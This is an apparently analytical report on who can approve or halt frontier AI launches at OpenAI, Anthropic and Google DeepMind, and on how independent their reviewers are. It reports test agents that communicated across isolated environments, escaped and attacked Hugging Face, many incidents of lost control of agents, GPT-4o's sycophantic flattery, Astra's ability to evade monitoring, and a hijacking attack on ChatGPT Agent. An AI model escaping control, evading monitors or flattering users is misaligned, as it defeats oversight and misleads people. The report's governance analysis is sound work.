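On August 18, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI conceded that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the rewrite, and added that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted the company was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do.

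In its announcement, which was more guarded than the headlines, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring together the safeguards for training and deployment, but gave no date. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 framework, and by early December it had not announced a new version. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 came out before the announcement, so it is not the promised revision.

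OpenAI has introduced stricter rules outside the framework, including the monitoring requirement, the safety cases and the reviews between stages. These probably make its research safer than the 2025 text alone would. But OpenAI announced them in separate posts that give no procedure for changing them. As far as the public texts show, the company could relax one of these rules without a recommendation from the SAG or an entry in a change log.

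It is also debatable how much was left in the old text for OpenAI to relax. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises the framework for covering misaligned models in internal use. But it objects that the safeguards sections generally do not specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's framework firmly requires certain security practices for High models and a halt at the Critical level. It does not guarantee any particular protection against misuse, because the misuse safeguards it lists are only examples. The leadership can also accept any remaining risk and approve changes to the framework itself, so even the firm requirements bind OpenAI only for as long as it keeps the current text.

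The November essay suggests what criteria OpenAI might want next. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI proposes shared standards that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models.

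A perplexity threshold would be numerical, unlike the current capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI says it will publish its progress on the measure. But a model's skill at predicting text is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI also proposed the threshold for the whole industry, partly so that cautious companies would not lose ground to others, and may not adopt it alone.

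## Who can stop a launch and who can overrule them

Many of the three companies' criteria call for judgement, so a launch often depends on who makes that judgement and who can overrule it. The table lists who holds these powers under the companies' policies and, for OpenAI, under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
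| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Internal experts draft the Risk Report; nobody named for a single launch | Nobody named |
| Who decides? | The CEO or the CEO's designee | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) on the Risk Report and the plans that follow from it; the RSO on "relevant" deployments | An unnamed governance function, if the model has reached a TCL or CCL |
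| Who can reverse the decision? | The board; its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can also halt a release | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| Is one safety reviewer's "no" enough? | No, and neither is the whole SAG's; the SSC's is, if it acts as a committee | Probably, if the reviewer is the RSO | Not public |

### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the SAG. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. It could therefore decline to renew the term of a member who had objected to several launches.

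The chair makes "any final decisions needed for the SAG", according to the appendix on decision-making in OpenAI's framework, which contains no voting rule. If most members opposed a launch and the chair supported it, the chair could apparently still recommend the launch to the leadership. One member's objection is certainly not enough to stop a launch.

A unanimous objection would not be enough either, because the leadership can decide without the SAG, which in OpenAI's words cannot "filibuster". The rule reasonably prevents a committee that fails to meet from blocking a product indefinitely, and it lets the leadership act before the group has convened if a model may need to be withdrawn in an emergency. But it also removes the default of no launch, because the leadership can, without breaking the framework, approve a launch before the review is finished.

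An override would probably leave some trace inside the company. OpenAI documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. However, the framework does not require leadership to explain in writing why it rejected a recommendation, or to tell the board that it did.

In the European Union, a second company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides OpenAI's most capable models, and its board is formally responsible for overseeing their systemic risk, according to the legal compliance framework that OpenAI published in May 2026. That document does not specify whether the Irish board could refuse a launch that the leadership in California had approved. It refers readers to the appendix of the 2025 framework for more on who decides.

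### The committee that can halt a release

Under the 2025 framework, the SSC can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action.

Other documents give the committee much more authority. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the SSC could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. That October, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation (a company with a public mission in its charter) controlled by the OpenAI nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware both secured commitments about the SSC in return for agreeing not to oppose the change.

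Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model meets the applicable risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the same power. This is a full veto, because the committee can stop a launch without showing that the model failed a written criterion, for example over a danger that nobody had thought to test for.

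The California agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety and security actions, through a contract between the corporation and the nonprofit. With a right of approval, OpenAI can't launch a model until the committee agrees, whereas with only a power to halt, the committee has to notice a problem and act before the launch date to stop the release.

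Outsiders can't tell which of the two applies to an ordinary release, because neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority is public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security" decisions. Releasing a new flagship model surely involves one, but it is less clear whether updating an existing model or giving a model internet access during a test does.

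As far as the agreement shows, OpenAI's CEO cannot overrule the SSC. The nonprofit's board might be able to narrow the SSC's authority, since the SSC is one of the board's committees. OpenAI would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change, but the agreement does not require the attorney general's consent.

OpenAI has not added any of this to the Preparedness Framework. An employee who relied on the framework alone would conclude that the CEO's decision stands unless the full board intervenes, and might never think to take an objection to the SSC. OpenAI wrote in its November 2026 account of safety reviews that the SSC oversees its decisions, but did not state there either that the SSC can refuse a launch.

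### Two formal requests for delay

When OpenAI's restructuring went through, Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the for-profit business.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, has since testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes him recalling two occasions when the committee "formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many others it asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

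Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a body outside management has delayed a launch at any of the three companies. A committee that can delay a model by asking for more data has real influence, even if it rarely issues a formal order. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee reviews at least some models before release and that their launch waits for the review.

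The testimony as quoted still does not show how strong the veto is. Kolter did not identify the models, the dates, the reasons or the length of the delays. He also spoke of requests, which management may have accepted without pushback because it believed it had to obey or because it was already inclined to wait. No public account describes the committee stopping a launch that the CEO badly wanted when a competitor was about to release a similar model, which would be a harder test.

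### What the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack

The SSC has authority over model development as well as release, so it could presumably have intervened in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. There were several earlier opportunities to intervene. According to Not For Private Gain, agents in supposedly separate test environments had been communicating on an improvised message board since May 12. An OpenAI team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance.

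On June 27, OpenAI staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the cyber evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The attack began on July 11.

The advice of June 27 shows that an organisation can have a powerful veto at the top and still lack one where it is needed. The responders knew the relevant facts, but apparently no rule required them to stop the test or refer the decision to someone more senior. The SSC had the authority, but it is not public whether anyone had told it about the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has since announced that the committee will oversee the investigation into the attack.

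The committee may also lack the help it needs to find such problems itself. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of nonprofit staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. The group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public, so the committee may have support that outsiders don't know about.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office negotiated the 2025 agreement, sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, 2026. He alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, it would be important to know how many of them OpenAI reported to the SSC. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG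 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

The suit names the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant alongside the corporation. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the allegedly unlawful practices. A judge could therefore impose, at his request, some of the restrictions that the committee had the power to impose.

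### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's policy requires the CEO and the RSO to jointly approve Risk Reports and the plans that follow from them, but it has no tie-break rule. The natural reading is that either can stop a plan by refusing to approve it. This would make the RSO the only individual safety official at the three companies with a veto in the published policies.

The veto's strength depends on what the CEO and RSO disagree about. Suppose the CEO wants to release a new model and the RSO considers the risk assessment inadequate. If the release is part of the plans under review, the RSO's refusal should hold it. If the launch falls between two Risk Reports, the RSO can hold it only if it counts as a "relevant" deployment decision. The RSO could presumably decide that it does, since the RSO interprets the policy.

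If the two approvers disagree about a model that is already on sale, Anthropic can't finish the Risk Report. The policy doesn't require it to withdraw the model in the meantime, so customers could keep using it.

The policy also doesn't specify what would happen to an RSO who refused. It describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff", but not who appoints or can remove the RSO, or to whom the RSO reports. The post is evidently senior. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took it over in October 2024, and the rules on complaints refer to executives who do not report to the RSO, which implies that some may. But if the RSO reports to the CEO, the CEO might be able to end a disagreement by appointing someone else. A rule that only the board can remove the RSO would prevent this, but the policy doesn't contain one.

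The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only learn of the decision afterwards, unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. They also receive the staff's comments, so they would see a serious objection if an employee had put it in writing. The LTBT can ask for an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic gives the reviewers 30 days to comment, but a request for a review does not suspend a launch.

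Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) both have more power in principle than the safety policy gives them. A company's board can normally instruct or replace its chief executive, and Anthropic designed the LTBT to choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. Using these powers over people to stop a particular launch would be slow and drastic.

Any Anthropic employee can also report a suspected breach of the policy, including anonymously. Anthropic must investigate promptly and notify the board if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. But the policy does not pause a launch during the investigation, so Anthropic might confirm a report only after the release.

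No public account describes an RSO refusing a launch or a CEO overruling one. The two may have agreed on every launch or settled their disagreements before either had to refuse.

### Google DeepMind's unnamed function

At Google DeepMind, a governance function must approve a model that has reached a capability level, but the current framework does not name that function. An earlier version, from 2025, gave three examples of bodies that might approve the company's response to an alert: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The company's website has described Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, as the leader of the AGI Safety Council. It has listed Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice president for responsibility, as co-chairs of the Responsibility and Safety Council.

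These councils may well be the governance function that the 2026 text mentions. Even if they are, the public knows only a few of their leaders. Google DeepMind has not published full membership lists or explained whether members vote, whether one member can block a launch, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule the councils. The 2025 text also named the councils only as examples, so the company could have used another body.

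The function would have strong veto power if it were a safety officer with no financial stake in the launch, but almost no veto power if it were the executive in charge of the product. There is no public record of the function rejecting a model or of anyone overruling it.

### The safety board that Microsoft bypassed

A launch can go ahead without a review body's approval even when that approval is formally required, as allegedly happened in an early case at OpenAI. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models for major risks before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used the then-unreleased GPT-4, without getting the board's approval.

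Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some had used an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. According to Kokotajlo, the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the tests.

The test went ahead without the board having a chance to object, so the board was bypassed rather than overruled. A technical control that keeps a model unavailable until the reviewers approve it would prevent this more easily than a rule about who has the final say. Microsoft may have regarded a small trial as too minor to need approval, in which case the two companies had not defined the board's scope clearly enough. The case is weak evidence about how a launch would go today, because it is old and OpenAI has since replaced its review process.

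### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, even though reviewers who had seen it before launch had doubts. The rollout finished on April 25. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI explained the decision on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its automated tests had looked good, and so had a trial of the new version with a small share of users. Some expert testers, however, had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have checked their impression. It launched despite the testers' doubts because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

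The testers' position resembled that of the engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, though far less was at stake. They had noticed a real problem but could not quantify it, and the available measurements supported launching. None of them could veto the launch. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because it covers dangerous capabilities and the update's fault was in how the model treated people.

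OpenAI then changed its review process, promising to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns". It also committed to blocking launches because of testers' impressions or indirect measurements, even if user trials went well. This commitment directly addresses what went wrong, and it is unusual because it lets evidence that can't be quantified stop a launch.

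OpenAI did not specify, however, who decides whether a tester's unease should block a launch. If the people responsible for the launch decide, they can still conclude that the doubts are too vague, as OpenAI did in April. A stronger rule would let a named tester hold the launch until someone more senior overruled the objection in writing.

Since then, OpenAI has held back at least one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but has not disclosed who made that decision. No public account describes the leadership going ahead with a launch over the SAG's objection. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because OpenAI's framework does not require the company to tell the public when its leadership rejects the group's advice.

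## How independent the reviewers are

Morton Thiokol's engineers knew the O-rings well, but they worked for a company with a strong reason to please its customer. A frontier developer's reviewers can be in a similar position. Readers can use five questions to help judge how much weight to give the reviewers' approval.

- Who appoints and pays the reviewer? People whose promotion or next contract depends on the developer have a reason to be lenient.
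- What may the reviewer see? Someone who receives only selected documents can do little more than check that they are consistent.
- Does the reviewer report before the decision? Later findings may improve the next launch or lead to a withdrawal, but they can't hold this one.
- May the reviewer publish unfavourable findings? If not, the developer can advertise a good review and bury a bad one.
- Does the launch depend on the conclusion? If it doesn't, even a perfectly independent review is only advice.

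Employees usually see more than outside reviewers but have more to lose by objecting. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), outside reviewers often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

### Reviewers who work for the developer

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives the capability and safeguard reports before the launch decision, so it does well on access and timing. It does badly on the other questions because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can overrule them without telling the public.

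Employees who help outside reviewers also take a risk. By late November 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. The blogger leaves open whether the dismissals were justified but expects them to discourage others. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the attack, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

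Anthropic employees draft the Risk Report, and other employees criticise it before the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approve it. Anthropic promises to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. It has published internal criticism at least once, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was released with a review by two Anthropic employees and another by METR. The current policy requires only that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) see internal criticism.

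Internal evidence can be biased towards a reassuring answer even when everyone acts in good faith, as a staff survey at Anthropic shows. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying mainly on the views of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined how Anthropic had collected those views.

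The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer. Anthropic also told employees at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed the company's next safety level.

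Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them directly to clarify what they meant, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these employees hard, but it had read only summaries of the exchanges. It noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied a higher risk.

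Google DeepMind does not identify the governance function that approves its riskier launches, so outsiders cannot answer most of the five questions about its internal reviewers.

### When Anthropic must use outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy requires an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one past the company's threshold for automated AI research. The public version counts as significantly redacted if a reader could not meaningfully judge from it whether Anthropic's conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

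Since version 3.2 took effect on April 29, 2026, the LTBT has also been able to request a review of any Risk Report. In all other cases, Anthropic only intends to "work toward" regular external review.

These conditions leave large gaps. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but had not crossed the research threshold, would not trigger a mandatory review even if Anthropic had redacted half the report. The condition on redactions makes some sense, because anyone can criticise a report that is public in full. But Anthropic's definition covers only what it has redacted, so it would not count evidence that was never in the report. The section that METR reviewed, for example, contained no redactions but relied substantially on unpublished material such as internal test suites and the staff survey.

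The rules on who may review are much stronger. A reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and everyone above them may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The policy also advises against teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic selects the reviewers but needs the LTBT's approval, so management can't choose a friendly reviewer by itself.

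Reviewers then receive a nearly complete report, with only the redactions that Anthropic needs for legal reasons. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them during the review. Anthropic also asks them to judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

The weakness of Anthropic's outside review is its timing. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the LTBT, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. The comments can therefore arrive 37 days after the board receives the report, by which time the CEO and the RSO will normally have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish the outside review before the board and the LTBT begin theirs. Even then, Anthropic would not have to change its plans if the reviewer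 disagreed.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer could confirm that both officers approved a Risk Report but would not judge whether they should have. The policy does not explicitly say that the LTBT has a right to approve this reviewer or that the conflict-of-interest rules apply to it.

This kind of check can still find problems. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy then required.

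### What METR concluded about the February report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. For the review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, which included five passages missing from the public one, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR then reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 Risk Report and published its review on May 8.

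METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. Besides the survey, it criticised a gap in the argument. Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate research, but AI could speed up progress dramatically without doing so, for instance by running all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

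METR agreed with the conclusion largely because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research, and there were no credible reports of the model doing so after months of public use. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone.

That would have mattered at a release gate, because a reviewer cannot be reassured by months of public use before the launch. If METR had reviewed the same argument before release and held a veto, it would probably have asked Anthropic for more evidence before approving the launch. Instead, METR began its official review on March 6, when the model was already public, and delivered the final versions 52 days later. The review could not affect the launch, though METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

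Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, because the two organisations were still testing the process. METR wanted later agreements to allow Anthropic redactions but not a veto. Anthropic let METR publish this review and requested no redactions. METR's criticism is good evidence that Anthropic will tolerate an unfavourable review, although the overall conclusion was favourable.

### METR inside Anthropic

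In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR embed assessors in the company. Six METR employees now work there, with desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may publicly object to them as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

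Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits to the assessors. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because the assessors may also work with other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It generally tries to share these details after an internal check if the reason is good enough. METR keeps the team separate, so even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic has encouraged staff to share information with the assessors as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

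METR is also fairly independent financially. It relies on donations and public bodies and takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR's *Featured Research* confirms that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although developers have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR still needs developers' cooperation to do this work, and would lose a developer's cooperation if a harsh report ended their arrangement.

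Anthropic's other outside evaluators have fewer rights than METR, which is in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The top tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

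Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, is a harder case. Anthropic is arranging for it to test models and safeguards. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially. A joint commitment of that size fits poorly with this aim, even if Accenture has many other clients and so does not depend "entirely" on AI developers. If Anthropic wanted Faculty to review a Risk Report under its policy, the LTBT would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

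Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that the regulator chooses the examiner, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Some critics see a conflict of interest like those in accounting and argue that only state regulation is sufficient. The announced terms do not require any launch to wait for METR's findings.

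### Outside testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* provides for outside testing if the company judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI can therefore launch a model without any outside test and still comply.

In practice, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and describes them as a supplement to its own tests under the framework. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it reported that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. Access to the final candidates matters because a model can change considerably late in training. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment and published a summary on June 26, 2026. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of the same model for deception and sabotage.

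These tests meet the timing criterion. But OpenAI reports outside findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so it decides which findings the cards include. It has not promised to hold back a launch if the findings are bad.

Embedded work at OpenAI began with a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. They could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but only under escort and on devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

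OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators, METR and Redwood, were not allowed to disclose any redactions independently. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

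The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that generous access is less useful when reviewers have little time. Three researchers had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

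### The four assessors of November 16

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and promised "employee-like access". On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the organisations can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's researchers, such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes and on Mother Jones.

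| Assessor | Question | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports, after any redactions |
| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its tests and monitors missed? | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after any redactions |
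| Transluce | How good and how complete are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and approved researchers | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

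Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six people will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that models have not attempted such subversion during internal use. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot.

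Under a separate rule, Apollo may publish what an employee tells it, such as that a monitoring system was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Employees who are not on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would make it hard for an employee to raise a complaint about the company with Apollo in private.

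Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since it mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire is still less suited than a nonprofit like METR to judge whether OpenAI's work is good enough.

Critics have focused on the gap between these terms and Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff the team can interview. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI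 was quietly abandoning, according to Head Topics.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessments yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI's reply reasonably defends starting small, but it does not show that the access resembles an employee's. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because Anthropic had announced much broader terms for METR a month earlier. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities only within a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. OpenAI and METR still had to agree on the scope of a second METR assessment, which covered OpenAI's monitoring.

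The choice of questions is a bigger limitation for judging OpenAI's release gate than access to Slack. The assessments cover training and internal use, and thezvi points out that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest to checking this in a second assessment planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to share how test results inform its release decisions. As at Anthropic, the announced terms do not require the company to wait for any assessor before a launch.

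### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind may consult outside experts when a model sets off an alert, but it decides when they are needed. It has no publicly known embedded programme comparable to those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Google did take part in an outside assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information the public report could include.

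The assessment covered whole companies, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. Examining internal models can catch dangers that a launch review would miss, but a participant could release a new model the day after the assessment without METR having tested it. The exercise shows that Google has let outsiders examine an unreleased model, but not whether anyone outside Google reviews the safety case for a particular launch.

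### Government testers

OpenAI and Anthropic also name the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among their outside testers. Governments, not developers, pay the institutes' staff, and they can hire people with national security expertise that a nonprofit may lack. But the institutes need the developers' cooperation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary.

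CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how useful such tests can be, but also that they can happen after launch. CAISI had early access to the system, which helped it understand the design, but it attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. It found two new security flaws and at first thought that attackers could not exploit them. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

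Neither institute is publicly known to have the power to block a launch at any of the three developers. An institute that found a serious danger could warn the developer and its own government. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer would still decide whether to release the model, unless a separate law required an audit or allowed the state to intervene.

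## What is recorded about a launch and when it is published

Outside reviewers who examine a launch afterward depend on what the developer recorded at the time. An engineering launch record includes the criteria in force, the evidence for each, the problems still open, any objections, any waivers, and the signatures of the people who approved the launch. The record also has to reach the right people, which didn't happen with the Shuttle's O-ring waivers.

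The developers publish parts of such a record in their system cards, which Google calls model cards. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports. The table compares OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra with what Anthropic's policy requires of a Risk Report.

| Item | OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic's Risk Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Capability thresholds, with test scores for biology | Capability thresholds, and whether Anthropic thinks it meets the recommended safeguard standard |
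| Evidence | OpenAI's test results and some from outside testers | Test results and safeguards for each model |
| Open problems | Several, including the model's ability to evade monitoring | The remaining risk from each threat |
| Objections | Some less alarming or incomplete outside findings, but no internal objections in the passage on the decision | Not required; internal comments go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) |
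| Waivers | No waiver procedure | Noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report |
| Signatures | The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and "leadership", without names | The policy names the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) as approvers |

### The card for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. The card's criteria are clearest for biology, where it gives the indicative thresholds that OpenAI's framework leaves out.

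| What the test measures | Level | Indicative threshold | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | High | 31% | 63.11% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 45.37% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | High | 80% | 90.00% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 63.46% |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells package | Critical | 0.600 | 0.528 |
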